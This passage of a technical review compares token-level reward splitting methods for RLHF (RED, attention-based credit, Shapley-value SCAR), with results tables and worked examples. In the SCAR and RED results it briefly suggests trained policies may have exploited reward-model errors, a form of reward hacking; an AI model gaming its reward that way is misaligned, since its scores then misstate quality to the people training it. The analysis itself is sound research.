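Only Qwen2.5 shows a large gain in reward. With LLaMA, the reward rose by only 0.004, but the win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 9 points. The mismatch is even stranger for DPO with LLaMA, which scored −0.055, slightly below the SFT model's −0.051, although GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the SFT model's 64.5% of the time, a higher win rate than PPO's. RED raised RLOO's score from 0.202 to 0.205.

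In direct comparisons on this task, RED beat PPO by 51.5% to 43.5% with LLaMA and by 51.5% to 46% with LLaMA3. Nearly all the percentages from GPT-4's judgments are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 comparisons per pair of methods. If so, the margins of 8 and 5.5 points are around one standard error and could be due to chance, while the margins on Nectar are at least two standard errors.

People were more favourable to RED. Twenty participants each picked the best of three responses on ten questions per dataset, and could choose more than one. On Nectar they chose RED's response 42% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. On TL;DR they chose RED's 46.5% of the time and PPO's 36.5%. With so few questions, the results may depend heavily on which prompts the team picked.

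### Rewards for helpfulness and costs for harm

The third task used the SafeRLHF dataset and two reward models. One scores how helpful a response is, and the other, the cost model, scores how harmful it is. RED splits each score separately, so every token gets a reward and a cost.

The team combined reward and cost in two ways. The simpler one, which they call reward shaping, subtracts a token's cost from its reward and halves the result. The Lagrangian method computes separate advantages for reward and cost, and adjusts the weight on the cost during training. In the table, each arrow goes from the result with the terminal reward to the result with RED.

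| Base model and method | Reward | Cost | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, PPO with shaping | 1.675 → 1.714 | 0.674 → 0.406 | 50.25% → 54.92% |
| LLaMA, PPO with Lagrangian | 1.382 → 1.549 | −0.184 → −0.280 | 67.23% → 67.30% |
| LLaMA, RLOO with shaping | 1.326 → 2.270 | 0.852 → 2.049 | 44.19% → 36.99% |
| LLaMA3, PPO with shaping | 14.870 → 14.242 | −0.445 → −0.766 | 58.21% → 65.28% |
| LLaMA3, PPO with Lagrangian | 15.363 → 16.571 | 0.033 → −0.102 | 51.58% → 57.26% |

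RED lowered the cost in all four PPO comparisons and raised the reward in three. With RLOO, it raised the reward by 0.94, but the cost rose by even more and the safe rate dropped from 44.19% to 36.99%. The SFT model started with a safe rate of 45.08%, so this training made it less safe.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to RLOO, which they say can't separate the two objectives. But the shaped objective, half of reward minus cost, already weighs one against the other, and it can be computed from the table. When RED was added, it fell from 0.24 to 0.11 for RLOO and from 7.66 to 7.50 for PPO with LLaMA3, and rose only for PPO with LLaMA, from 0.50 to 0.65. So in two of the three runs with shaping, RED did worse on the quantity it was meant to maximise, leaving aside the KL penalty.

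GPT-4's verdicts don't reflect the drop in safety. Its instructions put harmlessness first, but adding RED to RLOO still raised the win rate against the SFT model from 28.5% to 30.5% and lowered the loss rate from 27% to 24.5%. Either the cost model overstated the harm or GPT-4 failed to detect it.

### What a score for unfinished text means

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a reward model on complete responses leaves the scores of partial ones undetermined. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only final scores, and many sets of token rewards add up to the same final score.

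For the film review, prefix scores of (−2, −1, 3), (0, 0, 3) and (50, −50, 3) all fit the preference data equally well. RED turns them into rewards of (−2, 1, 4), (0, 0, 3) and (50, −100, 53). All three add up to 3, but the second is the terminal reward again and the third is nonsense.

The theorem concerns what the loss can determine, but a real network uses the same weights at every position, so its prefix scores might still be sensible. The summary that Huang's team logged isn't encouraging, because RED would give the tokens after the first a total of 5.52 points, more than eight times the summary's final score.

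RED can go wrong even when the reward model rates every fragment sensibly. Suppose the policy writes "I couldn't recommend it more", a rave review that scores 3. Until the last word, the text reads like a negative review. The table uses made-up numbers to compare the reward model's rating of each fragment with the expected final score, which accounts for how the policy is likely to continue.

| Word | Prefix score | RED reward | Expected final score | Change in expectation |
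|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | | 1.0 | |
| I | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| couldn't | −1 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| recommend | −2 | −1 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| it | −3 | −1 | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| more | 3 | +6 | 3.0 | +1.2 |

After "I couldn't recommend it", the policy writes "more" 80% of the time, for a score of 3, and otherwise ends on a negative note, for a score of −3. The expected score at that point is $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1.8$, but the prefix score is −3. RED therefore penalises three words that were leading towards a good review, then gives 6 points to the word that completes it. The rewards still sum to 3, and the reward-to-go of the earlier words includes those 6 points, so how much harm this does depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards, as the section on PPO discusses.

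### Testing the prefix scores

Rashid's team compared the reward model's preferences with people's on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Leaving out ties, the reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones. Each figure is based on about ten pairs, so the exact values mean little, but none of the three for shortened pairs is better than chance.

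A much larger test had a similar result. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models of several sizes on a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held out for testing. He tested whether a reward model could pick the preferred response when given only the first half of each. The last column of the table shows the result of a modified training method, described in the next part.

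| Base model | Whole responses, standard training | First halves, standard training | First halves, modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

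With standard training, accuracy on first halves is close to chance for the smaller models and reaches only 60% for the largest. First halves contain enough information for higher accuracy, because the same base models do far better on the same text once their training covers it (last column).

Nikulkov also measured the mean squared change in score from one token to the next, which is the mean square of the rewards RED would assign. For the standard Llama reward model it is 9.18, so a typical token would gain or lose about 3 points, whether or not it mattered to the response. The modified training reduces the mean square to 0.06, or about a quarter of a point per token.

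Some evidence, however, suggests that scores for partial responses can track final scores. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) scored partial responses to 50 prompts with a reward model built on DeBERTa, a network that reads text in both directions. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block of 32 tokens and 0.97 after the third.

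This result gives RED less support than it appears to. DeBERTa has to process each partial text separately, as if it were a complete response, whereas RED reads scores from the middle of a single run, at positions where the head was never trained. The responses had at most 128 tokens, so three blocks already cover most or all of the text. Correlation over a set of prompts can also be high because some prompts get better responses than others, which Nikulkov's test rules out by comparing responses to the same prompt. Finally, RED depends on the change at each token being right, and two scores 32 tokens apart can both be roughly correct while the steps between them are mostly noise.

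Li and colleagues considered a direct test of their token rewards infeasible, because nobody knows the true ones. So they showed 20 annotators responses with their token rewards and asked whether the rewards for the most important words looked reasonable. The annotators approved 97% of them, but this figure is hard to interpret without a comparison set of shuffled or random rewards. Nikulkov's test doesn't need true token rewards either, and anyone with a reward model and preference pairs can run it.

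### Training the reward model on partial responses

The proposed remedies all extend the reward model's training to unfinished text, but they differ in what a prefix score should mean.

Rashid and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry loss and applied it to prefixes. If people preferred one response to another, the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response should outscore the first $i$ tokens of the rejected one:

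$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c^{\le i}) - r(x, y_r^{\le i})\big)$$

Many of these labels are misleading because a rejected response may go wrong only in its last sentence. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, these errors average out, and the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that the first prefix belongs to the preferred response.

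The team tested the retrained reward model in reward-guided generation, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward model to help pick each next token, so it also requires scores for unfinished text. On TL;DR, always picking the highest-rated token gave a mean reward of 2.06 with the retrained reward model and 1.57 with the standard one. On a dialogue task, both gave a mean reward of −0.97.

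*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes giving each prefix the score of its best possible completion. If the best review for the prompt would score 5 and the best one starting with "slow" scores 3, then writing "slow" lowers the score by 2. RED would give "slow but moving" (−2, 0, 0). No token could earn a positive reward, because adding a token can't raise the score of the best possible completion. These scores assume the best possible completion, which the current policy may rarely produce.

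Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, aims for the expected final score. The previous section showed that differences in this quantity are the policy's advantages, which makes it the ideal input for RED. The method adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$0.01\sum_{t<T}\big(r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2 \;+\; 0.1\sum_{t<T}\big(r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y_{\le t+1})\big)^2$$

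The first penalty pulls every prefix score towards the final score, and the second pulls it towards the next prefix score. Both treat the target as fixed, so training adjusts the earlier score to match the later one. They correspond to the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods for training a critic. The penalty weights have to stay small. When Nikulkov used the first penalty alone on Llama and raised its weight from 0.01 to 1, accuracy on whole responses fell from 92.7% to 72.8%. At the chosen settings, accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of standard training for most models.

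In one example, a response meant to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 in place of 8. The standard reward model's score fluctuates from token to token throughout the response, while the modified model's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

The modified scores still aren't exact expectations. Nikulkov found that the remaining errors correlate with the scores, which wouldn't happen if the expectations were exact. Performance also depends on the data. A model trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset picked the better first half in 76.1% of held-out pairs from that dataset, but in only 54.5% of pairs from the Helpful-Harmless dataset. The expectation is also over the continuations in the training data, which may differ from what the current policy would generate.

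These remedies reduce RED's appeal, which was that it works with any existing left-to-right reward model. Nikulkov leaves token rewards for reinforcement learning to future work, but warns that single-token changes may be too noisy even after the modified training and suggests adding them up over a sentence or a reasoning step.

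## Splitting by the reward model's attention weights

Attention Based Credit (ABC), introduced by Chan and colleagues, divides a response's score among its tokens according to the reward model's own attention weights. The model already computes these weights when it scores the response, whereas SECRET, the earlier method that used attention, had to train a separate model for this. ABC came before RED and was the first of these splitting methods for RLHF. It uses only the score of the complete response, while RED also needs scores for unfinished text, which reward models aren't ordinarily trained to give.

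### From attention weights to token rewards

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer holds one vector, or state, for every token. Attention lets the state at one position take in information from others. The layer gives each visible position $i$ a positive weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes the positions' "value" vectors $v_i$ in those proportions:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

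Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and every head has its own weights.

The reward model computes its score from the state at the last token. ABC therefore takes the last token's attention weights over all positions in the last layer and averages them across the heads. Some of the weight falls on the prompt, which the policy didn't generate, so ABC keeps only the weights on the response and rescales them to add up to 1. Each response token's reward is its weight times the score.

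Suppose the review "slow but moving" scores 3, and its three words have attention weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The words' rewards are then 0.6, 0.3 and 2.1.

Chan and colleagues give two versions of the reward. The first adds these amounts to the terminal reward:

$$\hat r_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y) + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y)$$

The film review then gets (0.6, 0.3, 5.1), which adds up to 6, twice the original score. Doubling every score doesn't change which response is best, but it halves the relative strength of the KL penalty. The second version, the mixture that Li and colleagues later adopted for RED, keeps the total at 3:

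$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r(x,y) + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y)$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the review gets (0.3, 0.15, 2.55). The experiments held the total constant in this way. Chan and colleagues offer a proof that ABC preserves the optimal policy, and a later section examines that proof.

The split is non-causal because both the weights and the score depend on the whole response. If the policy had ended the review with "dull", for a score of −3, and the weights had stayed the same, "slow" would have received −0.6 instead of 0.6.

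ABC adds almost no computation. Fast implementations of attention discard the weights to save memory, as *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out, but ABC needs only one row of weights per head in a single layer. A bigger obstacle is that the policy and the reward model must use the same tokeniser. Otherwise "moving" might be one token for the policy and two for the reward model, and the weights wouldn't line up with the policy's tokens. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation because it makes many publicly available reward models harder to use.

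### Results against the terminal reward

The team compared ABC with ordinary PPO on three tasks, using the same PPO settings and KL target for both. The table gives the average reward over training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Policy | ABC | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (IMDb) | GPT-2 | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 |
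| Single-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 |

Because these figures are averages over training, a method that learns faster gets a higher figure even if both methods perform equally well by the end. Chan and colleagues expected ABC to make learning faster and steadier. If both rewards have the same optimal policies, ABC can produce a better final model only by helping PPO avoid a poor local optimum.

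The gain is clearest on film reviews. Over ten runs, ABC reached ordinary PPO's highest reward in fewer than half the steps PPO took, then exceeded it. Its runs also varied less. The reward rose steadily with $\beta$ and was highest at $\beta = 1$, where the mixture contains no terminal reward. On summarisation, the intervals overlap, and Cao and colleagues later had difficulty reproducing the results for that task.

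A policy can get a higher reward by drifting further from the reference model, and RED's experiments did not rule this out. Chan and colleagues addressed this for ABC by plotting reward against KL divergence during training. ABC's policy had a higher reward than ordinary PPO's at almost every level of divergence. The PPO policy drifted too far from the reference model and then had to move back towards it.

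Chan and colleagues also evaluated the dialogue task with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges pairs of responses. The judge preferred ABC's response to ordinary PPO's 69.32% of the time (±1.62 points). The difference in average reward is 0.77, which corresponds to a 68% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the judge and the reward model agree much more closely here than they did for RED. This could be a coincidence, because the rewards are averages over training and AlpacaEval uses different prompts. The team links the improvement to PPO's critic, whose loss was much lower with ABC (discussed further in the section on PPO).

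Giving out the score earlier might help even if the weights were uninformative. Besides a uniform split, which a later section compares with ABC, the team tried weights from the policy's attention instead of the reward model's. One variant averaged the policy's attention over the whole generation, and another used only its attention at the final token. On the film reviews, both performed about as well as the terminal reward and trained more stably. Since these variants also reward every token, ABC's larger gain suggests that the reward model's weights contain useful information about the score. This evidence comes from one task and a small model.

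### Every token gets the sign of the total

Attention weights can't be negative, so every token in a response with a positive score gets a positive reward. ABC gives "slow" a reward of 0.6, although adding the word lowers the score in three of the four contexts in the film review table. A factual error in an otherwise good answer also gets a positive reward, which is larger if the error's attention weight is high.

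Chan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a response with both good and bad parts tends to score near zero, which keeps the misplaced rewards small. But with small rewards, the policy learns little from the responses where distinguishing good tokens from bad matters most.

The argument also holds only if a score of zero means "neutral". It does for the film reviews, because their reward was a sentiment classifier's evidence for "positive" minus its evidence for "negative". But in a reward model trained on comparisons, the zero point is arbitrary. If every score were 4 points lower, "slow but moving" would score −1 and its words would get −0.2, −0.1 and −0.7. "Moving" would go from the most rewarded word to the most penalised. RED's differences wouldn't change. PPO's critic can learn to account for part of such a shift, but only to the extent that it can predict the attention weights.

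The missing signs are in the value vectors, which ABC does not use. If a reward model had a single attention head and an output layer that turned each value vector into a number, its score would be the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its attention weight.

| Word | Attention weight | Number from the value vector | Contribution to the score | ABC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.2 | −5 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
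| but | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| moving | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The last two columns both add up to 3, but only the contributions show that "slow" lowered the score. In a real reward model, which has many layers, the contributions are harder to read off. The weights still show only how much of a position's vector enters the mixture, and whether that raises or lowers the score depends on the vector.

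Chan and colleagues suggest replacing attention with an attribution method such as DeepLIFT, which detects negative contributions but takes more computation. Detecting them may not help, however. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) splits each reasoning step's reward over its tokens by their measured influence, and this worked better when every token was given the sign of the step's reward than when the signs could differ.

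### Weight on the last token and on punctuation

Cao and colleagues show ABC's rewards for a review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising a powerful and moving story. A large share of the reward goes to the final full stop, and the words that convey the opinion get almost nothing.

If the last token got nearly all the weight, ABC would be almost the same as the terminal reward. For example, weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 would split the film review's score into 0.03, 0.03 and 2.94. Since ABC clearly beat the terminal reward on film reviews, either its weights are usually more spread out than these or even small early rewards help a lot.

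Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, found a similar pattern in a sample response. Almost all the splits they tried, including several that don't use attention, put weight on the token that ends the response. They suspect this happens because the reward model's training signal enters through that token.

Attention weights concentrated on late tokens might even accurately reflect what the reward model does. In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and divided each test sequence into ten equal stages. Attention built up steadily from stage to stage in sequences the model judged correctly, but jumped near the end in those it misjudged. Zang then masked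 the text from the front, and accuracy stayed about the same until 80% of the text was masked.

On this evidence, the reward model's score depends mainly on the last fifth of the text, and a split that rewards the last fifth describes the model correctly. However, each sequence includes the prompt, which in HH-RLHF is often a long conversation that both responses share, so the first 80% may contain little of the response. Even if the description is right, passing the model's bias on to the policy would reward the policy for good endings.

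Punctuation is a separate problem. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Researchers call the tokens that collect this spare weight attention sinks. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), sinks in language models always seem to form at the first position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds them on punctuation and language tags in a translation model, and recommends filtering out such tokens before using the weights for anything else.

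ABC's rescaling removes the effect of an attention sink at the start of the prompt, but it also magnifies the weights on the response tokens. If 90% of the weight is on the prompt, a comma in the response with 0.5% of the original weight gets 5% of the reward.

Attention weight on a full stop can reflect information the model needs, though. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) erased the internal states of some tokens while models answered questions about short texts. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the model couldn't answer properly without the states at full stops and question marks, and could answer from those states alone. The same was true in only one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers, and in none of Gemma's.

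Some models gather the content of a sentence at its full stop, so a large attention weight there may reflect the words before it. Splitting the reward by these weights then misplaces it, because the weight belongs to the state at that position, which draws on the whole sentence, while the reward goes to the policy's decision to write a full stop. The earlier words can still get credit through their reward-to-go, but they would also get it under the terminal reward.

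### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already disagreed before ABC about whether attention weights show why a model gave a certain output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models on a range of language tasks and concluded that the weights mostly don't show this. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that led to equivalent predictions.

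Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. Alternative weights that give the same prediction are a problem if the aim is to find the one true reason for it, but not if a plausible account is enough, since there can be several. They also argued that a fair test has to consider the whole model, because its other parts learned to work with its attention weights. They proposed several such tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a measure of how much the weights vary between training runs. They found alternative weights that preserved the predictions, but these performed poorly when frozen and used in another model, so the original weights had captured something about the task that the alternatives hadn't.

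*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes a third position. It questions the use of attention to get faithful importance scores when saliency methods exist for that purpose. In RLHF, one reason to use attention is that ABC's weights take almost no extra computation, while some of the alternatives in the next two sections require running the reward model many times for each response.

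*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of this evidence came from encoder models that classify texts. A reward model also turns a text into a single output, but it is usually a much deeper left-to-right model, so the findings may not carry over exactly.

If they do carry over, Jain and Wallace's second finding is more serious for ABC. Suppose two reward models give every response the same score, but one has weights of (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) on the film review and the other (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). They rank responses identically, yet "slow" gets 0.6 from one and 2.1 from the other. Rashid's team proved something similar about RED, whose prefix scores can vary while the final scores stay fixed.

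Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply gives ABC some support, because a reward split can be useful without being a correct explanation. ABC's token rewards add up to the original score, so mistakes in the weights can slow learning but don't change which responses get the highest total reward. Weights that tend to be higher on influential tokens could therefore help, and the comparison with the policy's attention suggests that they did on the film reviews. But neither side of the dispute offers a way to tell from a token's weight whether it raised or lowered the score.

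### Other ways of reading attention

Averaging over the heads is one of ABC's weaker steps, because some heads indicate a token's influence much better than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns a weight for each head. The method removes parts of the input, measures how the model's output changes, and fits the weights so that the combined attention predicts those changes. Once trained, it matches methods that have to remove tokens many times for each new text. The work concerns language models, but the same procedure could be applied to a reward model, whose score is even simpler to measure.

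Cao and colleagues object to using the last layer's attention weights, arguing that much of the processing behind a score happens in earlier layers. By the last layer, the state at the final token already holds information from the whole response, and the attention weights there reflect only what that layer adds.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. Their method, AttentionPO, is the later method most similar to ABC. It asks a language model which of two responses is better, then weights each token in DPO by the attention it receives from the token that gives the verdict. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, weights from the last layer worked best, followed by the first layer and then the middle layers. Combining the attention of all layers through attention rollout lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval from 60.8%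 to 54.8%, still above the 49.0% of plain DPO.

The tokens with the highest average weights included "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", and negations such as "doesn". These words often decide whether an answer is right, which may be why their weights are high. Some may instead rank high because they appear in short answers. The weights in each response add up to 1, so a token in a one-word answer gets a high weight regardless of its importance.

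Other work follows attention through several steps. In a long mathematical solution, an early premise may affect the answer only through later tokens that draw on it, so the final token's direct attention may not reflect its influence. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the capacity of the links between them. Its method, FlowTracer, discards paths that never reach the answer and measures how much of the flow from the question to the answer passes through each token. Training then concentrates on the 40% of tokens with the most flow.

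To check these scores, the team blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems and had the model continue from there.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

High-flow tokens clearly affect the answer more than others do. But many of them are punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols, while nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Tracing several steps therefore corrects the bias towards tokens near the answer without moving credit away from punctuation. FlowTracer also uses the policy's attention, which shows how the model reached its answer. This may differ from what made a reward model score the response highly, which is what ABC needs to identify.

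*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) uses attention without treating it as a measure of each token's contribution. Its method, CompPO, leaves the reward at the end of the response and changes how PPO carries it back. At each token, the more concentrated the policy's attention is, the more of the later value CompPO passes back across that token, up to 90%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, CompPO reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for GRPO.

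Part of that gain came from a redesigned critic, so the team also shuffled the attention-based factors. This kept their overall distribution but broke the link between each factor and its token, and performance fell. It would help to run a similar test on ABC by shuffling the attention weights within each response. If the results didn't change, the benefit would have to come from the timing and unevenness of the rewards. Worse results would show that the weights were assigned to the right tokens.

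## Splitting by Shapley values

Attention weights don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. A more direct test is to delete the word and score the text again, but the result depends on which other words are present. In the film review, adding "slow" to an empty text lowers the score by 2, while adding it to "but moving" raises the score from 2 to 3. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added.

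### The response as a cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of players and a function $v$ that gives the payoff of any coalition (group of players). In SCAR (Shapley credit assignment rewards), Cao and colleagues treat the $N$ units of a response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences, as the players. The payoff $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when the units in $S$ keep their positions and blank spaces replace the rest. The film review table already lists $v$ for all eight coalitions of its three words.

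Suppose the words arrive one at a time, and each earns the change in score that it causes on arrival. Three words can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | slow | but | moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, but, moving | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| slow, moving, but | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| but, slow, moving | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| but, moving, slow | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| moving, slow, but | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| moving, but, slow | 1 | 0 | 2 |
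| **Average** | **−2/3** | **5/6** | **17/6** |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, and they add up to 3. RED uses only the words' order in the text, so its rewards are the top row, (−2, 1, 4). The Shapley value penalises "slow" much less, because "slow" earns 1 in the two orders where it comes last and completes the contrast. It also gives "moving" less credit, because "slow" hasn't always lowered the score before "moving" is added.

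For $N$ units, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of all units. The bracket is the amount that unit $i$ adds to coalition $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. For "slow", the formula weights the four possible contributions (−2, −1, −1 and 1) by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

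The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the payoff of the full coalition, provided that the empty coalition has a payoff of 0.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if a payoff is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

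Efficiency means that the tokens' shares add up to the response's score. Linearity means that one can split a helpfulness score and a harm score separately and combine the results afterwards. RED gives each token the change in score when that token is added to the ones before it. This rule also satisfies efficiency, the null player axiom and linearity, but not symmetry, so the case for Shapley values over RED's rule depends on whether symmetry is desirable in a text.

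### How SCAR chooses and pays its players

With $N$ units there are $2^N$ coalitions. Scoring them all is feasible for three words but not for a 53-token summary, the length Cao and colleagues used, so they use larger units for longer responses. The units are single tokens in very short responses, phrases in medium-length ones, and whole sentences in long ones. The phrases come from a constituency parser, a program that breaks a sentence into nested grammatical phrases.

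SCAR assigns a unit's Shapley value to its last token and zero to its other tokens. The choice of units can therefore change the rewards considerably. If the units in the film review are "slow" and "but moving", the three words get (−0.5, 0, 3.5). If they are "slow but" and "moving", the words get (0, 0, 3), the same as with the terminal reward alone.

The Shapley values of "slow" and "but" add up to 1/6 when the words are separate players, but the pair gets 0 when it is a single player. Zheng, Deng and Zhang call such a mismatch an attribution conflict in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*. They point out that existing methods take the grouping as given and have no theory of how to choose it. Grouping words by grammar is sensible, but a phrase can still contain both a good word and a bad one.

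SCAR then mixes the result with the terminal reward, as ABC and RED can. Cao and colleagues gave the Shapley values a weight of 0.8 for film reviews and dialogue, and 1 for summaries. With a weight of 0.8 and single words as players, the film review gets rewards of about (−0.53, 0.67, 2.87). The paper proves that the mixture leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and a later section examines the argument.

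In the review that ABC rewarded mostly at its final full stop, SCAR gives "moving" 4.0 points and "powerful" 2.2. Every word of "disturbing to sit through" gets a negative reward, but "sit" gets most of the penalty (−1.8) and "disturbing" gets only −0.5, so the individual numbers don't always match a reader's judgement.

### Owen values

Larger units reduce the number of coalitions, but that number still doubles with every unit added. SCAR therefore replaces Shapley values with Owen values, which apply when the players belong to groups. An Owen value is also an average over orders of arrival, but only over those in which the members of each group arrive together.

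Suppose "but moving" is a group. Four of the six orders keep its two words together, and averaging over those gives (−1/2, 3/4, 11/4). If "slow but" is the group instead, the result is (−3/4, 3/4, 3). Both splits add up to 3 and are close to the Shapley values of (−2/3, 5/6, 17/6).

Cao and colleagues calculate these values with SHAP, a software package for explaining model outputs. SHAP arranges the units in a tree, with small groups nested inside larger ones. At the top, it scores the text with only the left branch present and then with only the right. It then divides each branch's credit in the same way, once with the other branch present and once with it absent. If the two branches are equal in size, this turns one problem into four that are half as large, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the work.

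This reduces the number of scores needed from exponential to quadratic in the number of tokens. A balanced tree over 64 tokens requires 2,730 scores, not counting those for the full and blank texts, while exact Shapley values would require about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

How much this reduces the computation depends on the tree's shape. SHAP's documentation gives a quadratic runtime only for balanced trees, and grammatical trees can be quite lopsided. In the most lopsided case, every branching separates one unit from the rest, and each extra unit doubles the work. Sixteen units then take 65,534 scores, compared with 170 for a balanced tree.

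To save computation, SHAP limits the number of scores per text, by default to 500 (set in *_partition.py*). Once it reaches the limit, it stops using scores to divide the remaining groups and passes each group's credit down to its members. A balanced tree over 32 tokens needs 682 scores. If Cao and colleagues kept the default, some of the token rewards in their summaries were group rewards passed down to the tokens.

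Koo and colleagues, whose method also uses SHAP, state that Owen values provably equal Shapley values. The film review is a counterexample, and SHAP's documentation claims this equality only for linear models. Words don't interact in a linear model, so each word adds the same amount in every order and averaging is unnecessary.

### SCAR's results

Cao and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three tasks and used the same settings for every kind of reward within a task. The table gives the mean reward on test prompts over five runs.

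| Task | Policy | Terminal reward | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (IMDb) | GPT-2 small | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue (helpful part of HH-RLHF) | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR did best on all three tasks, and its rewards also rose faster during training. The paper doesn't define the ± figures. If they measure the variation between runs, 0.00 is surprisingly low for five separately trained policies.

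Language models also judged the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose SCAR's summaries over those of ordinary PPO 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's dialogue responses 56.3% of the time. Each figure comes from about 1,000 prompts, so the standard error is around 1.6 points, and random variation in the prompts is unlikely to explain either result.

For dialogue, the reward gap of 0.38 corresponds to a 59% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, which roughly matches the judge's preference. For summaries, the gap of 2.75 corresponds to 94%, far above the judge's 61.2%. The summarisation reward model matched human preferences on only about 74% of validation pairs, so the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors, as may also have happened with RED.

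Cao and colleagues checked for this kind of exploitation by plotting reward against KL divergence. SCAR achieved higher rewards than ordinary PPO at the same divergence. But they plotted this only for film reviews, and the reward differs most from the judge's assessment on the summaries.

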